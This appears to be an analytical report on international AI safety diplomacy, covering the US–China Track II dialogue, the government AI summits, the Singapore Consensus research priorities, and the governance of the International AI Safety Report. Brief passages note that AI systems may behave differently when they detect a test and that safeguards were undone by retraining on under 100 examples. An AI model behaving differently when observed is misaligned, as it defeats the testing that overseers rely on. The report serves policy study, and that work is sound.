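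DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a similar exercise, from a US–China series whose organisers it does not name. In the role-play, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon from "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" to hit the other country's plane and kill the pilot. The participants quickly recognised that neither government would believe it was an accident. They then discussed how each country should test its weapons beforehand and investigate an accident afterwards, so that the other would have some reason to believe its explanation. A former American official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", though the article includes no Chinese account of it.

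The dialogue's most visible product is a pair of glossaries. By the interim report in April 2024, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Tsinghua CISS reported "joint interpretation" of 25 of them, but Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes two parallel glossaries, one by each team, that let readers compare what the two sides mean. The American glossary appeared in August 2024 and draws heavily on US Defense Department documents, although its definitions are unofficial. Xiao and Zhu acknowledge that the teams still disagreed about the difference between autonomy and intelligence.

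The American entry for "existential risk" covers any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. AI safety researchers usually use the phrase to mean human extinction or something close to it. An official who heard the phrase used in both senses could easily think the speakers agreed on how bad the danger was.

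The teams later added terms about AI risk. At the Munich round in February 2025, they proposed 20 and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The work is slow, but Xiao took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after what she described as ten years of difficult discussions.

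### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

The main influence participants claim for the dialogue is on the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. The statement is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command and control because it does not rule out AI in supporting systems such as early warning. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team, considers a total ban unrealistic.

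The two teams in the dialogue had reached the same position at least seven months before the leaders' statement. In April 2024, Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams had "built a common understanding" that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Kahl told the webinar in January 2025 that the teams were proud that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle". He implied a connection but did not quite claim that the dialogue caused the statement. Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is hard to accept, because the American glossary appeared less than three months before the Lima meeting and defines terms such as "meaningful human control" without proposing a rule for nuclear weapons.

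The idea also appeared in the press. In February 2024, Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* quoted the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who suggested that the two governments commit to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. He called this "not a huge sacrifice" but "meaningful symbolism". Officials looking for an easy agreement could therefore have found the idea there. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China instead credits the official talks of May 2024 with producing the nuclear agreement later that year. The newsletter does not explain how, and the official talks and the Track II dialogue could both have contributed.

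Schneider noted at the webinar that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while her side was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Beijing may therefore have had further to go in setting out a public position. The Tsinghua team could have helped because, as Xiao and Zhu explain, both institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. But outsiders do not know who read these reports, whether anyone used them, or what advice Xi received before Lima.

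Chinese and American security experts, some with good access to their governments, had discussed and accepted the principle before the leaders did. This may have made the principle easier for officials to propose, but nobody has shown that the leaders' agreement depended on the experts' discussions.

A participant in the Thailand series made the broader claim to DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been on the agenda of the November 2023 summit without Track II dialogues. The participant argued that someone had to make officials comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant spoke anonymously and has an interest in crediting the dialogues.

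### How the participants answer sceptics

In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded during a United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics, Hass told Edelman he had heard people inside and outside government doubt that non-officials could advance these discussions. Edelman, who had just appeared on stage with Xiao, accepted that a Track II dialogue has no more access than official talks. But he argued that it can offer better ideas, because officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" of every issue. He said governments can then adopt the ideas or walk away, with "total deniability".

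Deniability makes it safer to discuss an unpopular idea, but it also makes influence very hard to prove. A government that can deny any connection with a proposal can also adopt it without giving credit, so participants can reasonably say that a lack of public credit doesn't show they had no influence. By the same reasoning, a similarity between their proposals and later policy is only weak evidence that they had any.

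Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, especially the fear that terrorists or criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither Edelman nor Hass claimed that it had made the two governments trust each other. Hass described its progress as "jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others advancing the talks. Xiao said in January 2025 that the experts had built trust among themselves, but she thought tension between the two countries had limited their progress. Chinese participants face the same doubts, and Tsinghua CISS's May 2026 podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* has a segment on whether Track II is "merely talking".

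### The official talks

The first official US-China talks on AI, in May 2024, were a test of whether unofficial dialogue prepares governments to negotiate. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held their ninth round that February. In January, Graham Webster and Hass had warned in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* that without common objectives the official channel could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances". Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Track II dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the official talks.

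When the governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Chinese side turned to export controls, and the talks ended without a joint statement or project. Hass later called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides had expected different agendas. The governments had not settled an agenda beforehand, and a Track II group can only suggest topics.

The delegations also differed. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, with technology ministries and agencies in supporting roles. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes included technical experts. China seems to have treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while the United States wanted to discuss specific risks, so having technical experts there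 did not help much.

AI Safety in China reported that both governments indicated later in 2024 that a second round was likely, but it did not take place. The subject returned when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Hass and Chan in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Scott Bessent's Treasury prepared the visit, and its officials signalled beforehand that the leaders would discuss AI threats from "nonstate actors". The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been working on the same theme, but Anthropic's Mythos model is enough to explain the choice of topic. It had recently found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent referred to it when he explained why the governments needed to talk.

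After the visit, Bessent expected official talks within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. But on 3 September, CISS published *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article on how the two countries should work together on AI safety, with an editor's note that described the dialogue as still to come. Xiao wrote that the two countries had held no formal AI talks in the previous two years. The agreement that followed the September summit is not a session of the dialogue and does not give scientists a seat.

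Attendance was an open question from the start. Concordia AI's newsletter noted in May that the format of participation was unclear. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged both governments to pair senior officials with genuine technical experts, citing the failure in Geneva. These experts need not be academics, since governments could also send staff from their own agencies or invite people from AI companies. University scientists may have more influence through what they write. In the English version of her September article, published by Tsinghua CISS, Xiao suggests that the official talks use the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report.

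## The government AI summits and the Singapore conference of 2025

The US–China talks are closed to almost everyone, but governments have also discussed AI at four large summits, all of which included some scientists. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chooses the theme and the guests. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a meeting where researchers agreed on a list of research priorities, without an agreement for governments to sign.

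### Who was at Bletchley Park

The British organisers wanted a small event. Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who helped plan it, announced about 100 places, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Officials promised in the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) to bring in a "small number" of countries, academics and others who had "already done thinking in this area". That favoured people already worried about the most advanced AI, much as the 2023 guide for dialogue organisers had recommended.

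The UK government's list of organisations confirmed for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries, not counting the host. Of these, 46 are listed under "academia and civil society", 40 are companies or industry groups, 27 are governments and seven are international organisations. Most entries in the first group are think tanks, charities and campaign groups. Only 17 are universities or parts of universities, so industry outnumbered them by more than two to one. Oxford appears three times and Stanford twice, which leaves 14 separate universities, nine of them American or British and none Chinese. Adding four publicly funded research institutes, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, brings the academic share to 18%.

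These are counts of organisations, and a count of people could differ. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, belonged to two of the listed organisations, the Université de Montréal and the Mila research institute. The government entries don't include names, so the list doesn't show how many professors came as advisers to a national delegation.

Academics at the Bletchley summit could speak at the first day's roundtables, which UKAuthority's *UK government stages AI Safety Summit* describes as discussions with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on subjects including risk thresholds. Others could contribute to events and consultations beforehand. Only governments signed the final declaration, 28 of them according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The most substantial job for scientists came after the summit, with what became the International AI Safety Report, which the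 governments at Bletchley commissioned with Bengio as chair.

### Safety moves to the margins

South Korea dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title but kept safety on the agenda. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, which compares the four summits, lists 27 participating countries for Seoul and a declaration on "safe, innovative & inclusive AI". The interim version of the scientific report was released there. eTrade for all finds that "safety" and "risk" dominated the language of Bletchley and Seoul, and that Paris replaced them with "innovation", "governance" and "the public good".

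The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). Ali Knott, an academic at Victoria University of Wellington, gave an early count of 58 signatory countries in *Paris AI Summit summary*, while Abraham's table lists 61. Knott noted that the signatories had agreed on nothing concrete about AI risks. They had not even mentioned the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, although its first full edition had appeared the month before.

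AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* suggests two reasons why the scientists' work made so little impression. The work was long, and a former Chinese ambassador to the UK (probably Fu Ying) suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read"). It was also "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred practical tools to rules. This is some evidence that the audience thought the work lacked relevance more than credibility, so a shorter report would probably have fared no better.

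A participant admitted in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the safety community had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. In this account, the governments in Paris mainly wanted to show their commitment to faster AI development.

Scientists in general still had a place at the Paris summit. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, gave the keynote, and Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) counts nearly 100 events during the summit week. The French AI minister and the president's summit envoy helped open one of them, a scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. John McDermid, a safety researcher at York, spoke on a panel that week and wrote about it in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (2025). Academics probably had more chances to speak in Paris than at Bletchley,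 but many of these were at events where governments were not negotiating.

The New Delhi summit was far bigger, with hundreds of thousands of participants, and its focus shifted decisively from hazards to spreading AI's benefits, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Scientists again had places on the programme. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that Bengio discussed the second edition of the safety report with the sociologist Alondra Nelson, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo and the head of the UK's AI Security Institute. A centre at National Law University Delhi also co-organised an official satellite meeting, according to CADE's *Multistakeholder AI governance event held in New Delhi*. Academics could get into an event of this size fairly easily, but they had much more competition for officials' attention.

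### Meetings around the summits

As safety became less prominent on the official programme, its advocates organised their own events nearby. Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe launched AI Safety Connect during the Paris summit. Hodes complained in Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation* that "the word safety keeps missing from the title", and said he feared it was missing from the agenda too.

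AI Safety Connect meets about every six months, at the AI summits and at the UN General Assembly. According to Electronics Media, the organisers of its September 2025 meeting in New York included FAR.AI, Mila and The Future Society, and the UN missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil co-hosted it. In New Delhi, AI Safety Connect ran three events, including demonstrations of safety tests and an evening for industry. The industry evening took place hours after India's technology minister announced a set of "Frontier AI Commitments" at the main summit (ANI, 2026), so safety still had some place in the official programme.

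Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists nine speakers at the third event, on 20 February, including ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, the head of the OECD and a vice president of the World Bank. Only Stuart Russell was listed with a university post, and he gave an introduction before the panel began. The sponsors included the moderator's firm and the Future of Life Institute, which panellist Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. AI Safety Connect gave safety advocates access to ministers that the main programme might not have offered, but it did much less to bring in academics from outside their circle.

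Teo argued at the event for listening to researchers. She said a small country cannot write the rules for AI systems from elsewhere, but it can turn scientific knowledge into policy. She compared this with aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after research, tests and simulations.

Researchers have also run a larger meeting of their own. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell leads, held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the summit. The OECD listed a livestream and speakers including Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The conference was free, but according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people had to submit a statement of interest or a proposed talk and wait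 for an invitation. It was still more open than IDAIS, since a doctoral student unknown to the organisers could apply.

The first conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The call had no visible effect on the statement that governments signed a few days later.

The second conference took place at UNESCO in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, the week after the New Delhi summit. Russell had told the audience in New Delhi that more than 1,300 people had registered. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. Both figures may be right, since some registrants do not come and other attendees are not researchers. Either way, the conference drew many times more scientists than any IDAIS meeting.

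By then, IASEAI had several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations. Its conferences also include ordinary research. The German institute DFKI presented papers there and ran a workshop to encourage later collaboration between disciplines, according to its *IASEAI2026 conference*.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore conference of 26 April 2025 was smaller than the government summits. More than 100 people from 11 countries met to agree on which technical problems in AI safety most need research, and they left out AI policy.

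A committee of eight planned the meeting, and the report lists all of them under a university or Mila. Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, three of the four founders of IDAIS, were members. Singapore's officials call the participants "the best global minds" in *Strengthening global AI safety*, but the phrase does not explain how they were chosen. The contributor list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to whom the organisers wanted. The table compares it with the Bletchley list, using the affiliations printed in each.

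| | Bletchley 2023 (organisations) | Singapore 2025 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their units | 17 (14%) | 32 (28%) |
| Publicly funded research institutes | 4 (3%) | 14 (12%) |
| Non-profits and other bodies | 25 (21%) | 26 (23%) |
| Companies and industry groups | 40 (33%) | 21 (19%) |
| Governments and international organisations | 34 (28%) | 20 (18%) |
| Total | 120 | 113 |

The columns count different things, but the difference in academic share is large enough to be meaningful. Academics were the largest group in Singapore, at 41%. Some people are hard to classify. Noah Goodman is listed under Google DeepMind but is also a Stanford professor, and Zico Kolter is listed under Carnegie Mellon but also sits on OpenAI's board.

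The committee wrote a consultation draft before the meeting, based on the International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas from companies, government institutes and academics. It sent the draft to all participants and revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion at the conference. The final text covers points of "broad consensus". The report names contributors, who took part as individuals, but nobody signed it the way scientists sign an IDAIS statement, and being named commits a person to less than signing does.

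Song and colleagues sort the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of effects on society, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers work on a system before release. Researchers have to specify what the system should do, build it to that specification, and verify that it meets it. They also have to check that the specification was what people needed in the first place.
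- **Control** covers monitoring and intervention after release, both for single systems and for the wider set of AI systems in use.

The line between development and control depends on what counts as "the system". A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of development if the system includes the filter, and a form of control if the system is only the language model behind it.

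The report also lists "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing results. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash hurts both. Song and colleagues think rivals in AI could likewise share work on risk thresholds and some verification methods. This is more useful to a government than a general appeal for cooperation because it separates research a country can share from research it will want to keep to itself.

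Davies presented the Consensus as a sign that global agreement on safety had survived Paris. This overstates what Singapore achieved, because scientists can agree that a problem deserves research while their governments disagree about whether to regulate it. Three staff members from the UK's AI Security Institute contributed a few months after their government had refused to sign in Paris, but they did so as individuals and were agreeing on what to study. No US federal official is listed as a contributor.

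### The second Singapore meeting

The clearest result of the conference was a second exchange, which Singapore held on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2025) had called itself a "living document". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from 13 countries, a steering committee of 14 and a secretariat with staff from Singapore's media and technology regulator, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute.

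All eight members of the original committee returned, and Andrew Yao joined them, so all four IDAIS founders now helped to steer the Singapore process. Max Tegmark was listed under MIT in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he co-founded, in 2026. The names changed much more outside the committee. Only about 30% of the people named in 2026 had also been named in 2025, whereas 66% of the signatories at the Shanghai IDAIS meeting were repeat signatories. The newcomers included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas no large Chinese AI company had been on the 2025 list.

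Bengio and colleagues also revised the text, making societal resilience a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They gave more attention to open-weight models and to AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

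There is less evidence that the first report led to the funding and joint work it was meant to encourage. It does not seem to have produced a dedicated fund or a joint research project. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still wrote that they "hope" the consensus can inform research funding. They also wrote that investment in AI capabilities continued to outpace work on safety. Funders may have used the priorities without saying so, but nobody has shown that they did.

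### What remains after a meeting

The Paris summit had neither a permanent secretariat nor a commissioned product. Knott observed that its statement did not really ensure another summit. Another took place because India was willing to host it, but the new host could start again with a different theme.

The Bletchley summit had no permanent secretariat, but it commissioned a report, which gave the scientists who wrote it a reason to keep working together after the politicians had moved on. When interest in safety faded at the Paris summit, they still had a second edition to prepare, which Bengio could then discuss with ministers in New Delhi.

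The Singapore conference of 2025 produced a document and had people to maintain it. Singaporean officials helped to coordinate the writing, and the conference gained a formal secretariat with its second meeting. AI Safety Connect also has regular organisers, but it has mostly led to further meetings, though Miailhe said in New Delhi that it would soon publish findings from its private talks between scientists and industry leaders.

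Singapore's government wanted a second exchange and was prepared to host it, and a government that wants a series to continue will usually provide staff. The secretariat may therefore be a result of that commitment as much as a cause of the second meeting. The Bletchley report is better evidence that a secretariat helps a meeting's work continue, because the report kept going after several of the governments that had asked for it had clearly lost interest.

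Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host one in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss seem to have noticed the problem of continuity. In NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti promises "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, but he does not promise a permanent secretariat.

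Safety is again among the official aims at the Geneva AI Summit of 2027, as half of a theme called "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and bars sponsors from influencing the agenda. The government chose the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to lead the preparations.

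Before the 2027 Geneva summit, researchers can take part in a series of events called "Road to Geneva", which is also open to governments, businesses and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). An early consultation drew 55 written submissions, 52 with substantive answers, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). ICT4Peace collected them under the Chatham House Rule, so the public cannot tell how many came from academics.

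## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what harm they may cause and how to reduce that harm. It makes no policy recommendations. An interim edition came out in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

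The governments at Bletchley Park agreed in November 2023 to support such an assessment. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, with a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to the UK government (2025). The series had no permanent mandate at the start. The first plan was for one report in two versions, both due in 2024, but the second version slipped to January 2025. By then the UK had agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat, and Bengio stayed on as chair for another year.

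### Who controls the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles and procedures for the report in February 2024. The chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and content, including wording, and appoints a group of senior advisers. Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The secretariat handles recruitment, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

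Governments therefore advise on the text but do not approve it. In a press release that month, the UK government promised that countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", which overstated their role. At the UN's climate panel, governments approve the main summaries line by line. If members of the AI report's panel cannot agree, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still object may have a differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

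The principles provide for publishing writers' names and giving them shared credit, but do not mention pay. The contributor lists show the writers' employers but not who pays for their time on the report, so outsiders can't tell how many are paid, seconded or volunteering.

The interim report had no separate section on open-weight models. In a closing note to it, Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, asked companies and civil society for evidence and hoped that the contributors would jointly choose what to improve. The topics they added for the January 2025 report included a section on how open-weight models affect the risks of AI.

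Planning for the next edition ran from February to July 2025, and two advisers helped the chair. After that, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), specialists outside the team read early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. These reviewers included Meta, which has released open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which distributes them, so both had a commercial interest in this chapter. The writers and the chair considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

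Some of the evidence came out before the full chapter, in the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also cited research in which people undid some safeguards by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. The full chapter appeared in February 2026, now in the part of the report on managing risks.

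Nobody outside the process can tell whether Meta's comments changed the chapter, because the principles do not require anyone to publish reviewers' comments. Shared credit also makes it hard to know who drafted the chapter. The procedures formally covered only the first report and were due for review before another, but the UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still referred readers to them after a July 2025 update.

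### From the interim report to the second edition

| | Interim, May 2024 | First, January 2025 | Second, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, as announced | 75 | 96 | over 100 |
| Writers, including lead writers | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| International organisations on the panel | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | 0 | 14 | 18 |
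| References | 861 | 1,366 | 1,451 |

For 2026, the chair, writers, advisers and panel seats add up to 92 people, including two advisers who helped the chair with planning. The announced figure of "over 100" presumably includes some of the outside reviewers.

The interim report took about six months. Bengio kept companies out of it to avoid conflicts of interest, though he acknowledged that they had driven most recent advances and had done risk research the report needed to cite. An asterisk marks references that came from AI companies or mainly from their staff. He let companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's Zhipu, review drafts of the first full edition. In 2026 OpenAI joined the reviewers, which included no Chinese companies that year.

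*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers developments up to 5 December 2024, when the writing ended. OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier systems in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note about the results, admitting that he was one of many experts who had until recently thought one of them out of reach. The risk assessments in the main text were already slightly out of date when the report appeared.

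Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in the First Key Update of October 2025 that the shorter updates were introduced because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication. The first update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. Smaller teams wrote them, with 18 people on the first and 13 on the second.

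The second full edition made two larger changes. It used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios, and it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced systems.

### Professors, officials and doctoral students

The first edition is best for comparing the groups because it lists every panel member's name and employer. The second lists only the countries and organisations, and refers readers to a website for the names.

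| Main employer, January 2025 | Writers | Senior advisers | Expert Advisory Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 (57%) | 22 (69%) | 5 (15%) |
| Research institutes | 3 (10%) | 3 (9%) | 3 (9%) |
| Non-profits, think tanks and associations | 9 (30%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (6%) |
| Governments and international organisations | 0 | 2 (6%) | 20 (61%) |
| Companies | 0 | 2 (6%) | 3 (9%) |
| Independent | 1 (3%) | 0 | 0 |
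| Total | 30 | 32 | 33 |

Including Bengio, 54 of the 96 contributors were academic scientists. The research institutes include Mila in Montreal and the Alan Turing Institute in London. A few are foundations or partnerships rather than strictly public bodies. The two senior advisers in the company row moved to companies after contributing, one of them to Meta. The lists usually give one affiliation per person, so they may omit other company posts.

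Two thirds of the writers were academic scientists, compared with a quarter of the panel, which included professors from São Paulo, Seoul and Madras as well as civil servants, government science advisers and a Sony executive. Some panel members are hard to classify. Italy's nominee, Andrea Monti, is listed under the University of Chieti-Pescara in 2024 and as legal expert to a government undersecretary in 2025. But the difference between the two groups is too large to depend on how such members are classified.

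By February 2026 the academic share had fallen to 55% among the writers and risen to 88% among the senior advisers. Twelve of the 33 writers worked for non-profits and think tanks, several of which, such as Forethought and Apollo Research, specialise in the risks of advanced AI. Thirteen of the writers had written for the previous edition, while 23 of the 24 senior advisers had served before.

The contributor lists do not give ranks, but many of the writers were early in their careers. Stephen Casper and Shayne Longpre at MIT, Rishi Bommasani at Stanford and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton were all doctoral students when they worked on the first edition. Senior people contribute their reputations and judgement to the Safety Report, while younger ones do much of the reading and drafting. By contrast, only one doctoral student signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

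The younger writers get unusual visibility in return. Ministers launch the report, and employers advertise their staff's part in it. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) publicised the role of researchers at Princeton's policy school. The Carnegie Endowment's page for the second edition lists only Singer and Munga (2026) as authors, though Scott Singer was one of 33 writers and Jane Munga one of 24 senior advisers.

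Writers also give up the freedom to recommend a ban or a licence in the report, even if they think the evidence supports one, and the chair may overrule them on wording. The second edition's disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it. This protects contributors who disagree with a passage, but it also means a government can't quote a passage as any particular scientist's position.

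Panel members see the evidence before it is public, can press for topics at the scoping stage, and have the right to record a dissent. In exchange, they accept a text they do not control. They are also expected to share and promote its findings in their own countries, according to *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government's list of panel members, updated in July 2025. A professor on the panel gains contact with government but comments as a country's nominee instead of as an independent scholar.

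The panel is also much more international than the writing team. In 2026, nine of the 14 writers at universities worked in the United States, and nobody on the team was listed at a university or research institute outside North America and Europe. The panel included nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the writers and senior advisers make the report credible and the panel is supposed to make it legitimate, although commenting on a draft is a weak form of participation.

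### The missing American seat

The first edition named Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American nominee. By July 2025 the UK's list had Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, in his place, so the Trump administration filled the seat at first. The Second Key Update in November still referred to representatives of 30 countries.

The second edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including every country on the January 2025 list except the United States. The launch announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), referred to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only if the EU, the OECD and the UN are counted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on Bengio's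 own website, gives the number of countries as 29.

Bengio confirmed when the report came out that the United States had declined to support it. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one, and that broader agreement would have been better. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, so the reasons for the refusal are unknown. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general rather than objecting to the text.

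Nominees do not sign the report as scientists sign a consensus statement, and a dissatisfied nominee can already add a footnote. If the United States had filled its seat and used a footnote, other governments would have learned what the Americans disagreed with. Because the seat is empty, those governments can infer only that there was a disagreement or that Washington had lost interest.

The US withdrawal did not stop publication, which is the best evidence for letting governments comment on the report without requiring their approval. If every government had needed to approve the text, American officials could have delayed it or bargained over its wording. American researchers and companies stayed involved: the writing team included people from Stanford, MIT and Harvard, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. The withdrawal is still a considerable political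 loss, because most of the leading developers are American and only the US government has direct authority over them.

### How governments have used it

Each edition was timed for a summit and included a foreword by a minister from the host country (South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026). The forewords show that the hosts wanted to be associated with the report, but they are weaker evidence that its findings affected what the hosts did. In January 2025 the UK government expected the findings to inform "crucial discussions" at the Paris summit, but the summit's statement did not mention the report.

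Parliament's documented use of the report is also modest. DSIT, the British technology department, wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons select committee that examines government policy, to present the first edition as a scientific evidence base for policymakers. The letter does not show that the committee relied on the report.

Other governments have helped to publicise the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that officials later updated for the second edition, summarises the findings and names the Australian nominee, Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO. It also lists four Australian organisations that commented on drafts. Panel members are supposed to encourage this kind of engagement in their own countries. It informs officials, though they may not act on what they read.

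The report has had a more visible effect on the work of other experts. The organisers of the Singapore conference based their consultation draft partly on it, and Xiao Qian has proposed its risk categories for the official US–China talks. One of its main ideas, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", is that governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a similar "evidence challenge" in the UN panel's first report, published in July 2026. Bengio co-chairs that panel, so the resemblance may be due more to him than to the Safety Report's influence.

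The report's influence on legislation is hard to trace because it makes no recommendations that could be compared with a law. A civil servant who learns about a danger from the report may cite the original study, or nothing at all. Without citations, it is hard to prove either that lawmakers used the report or that they ignored it.

Bengio told the newsletter Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit, but thought such events helped countries coordinate informally. He also said that risk management was progressing much more slowly than AI itself, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

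### Scope, host and chair

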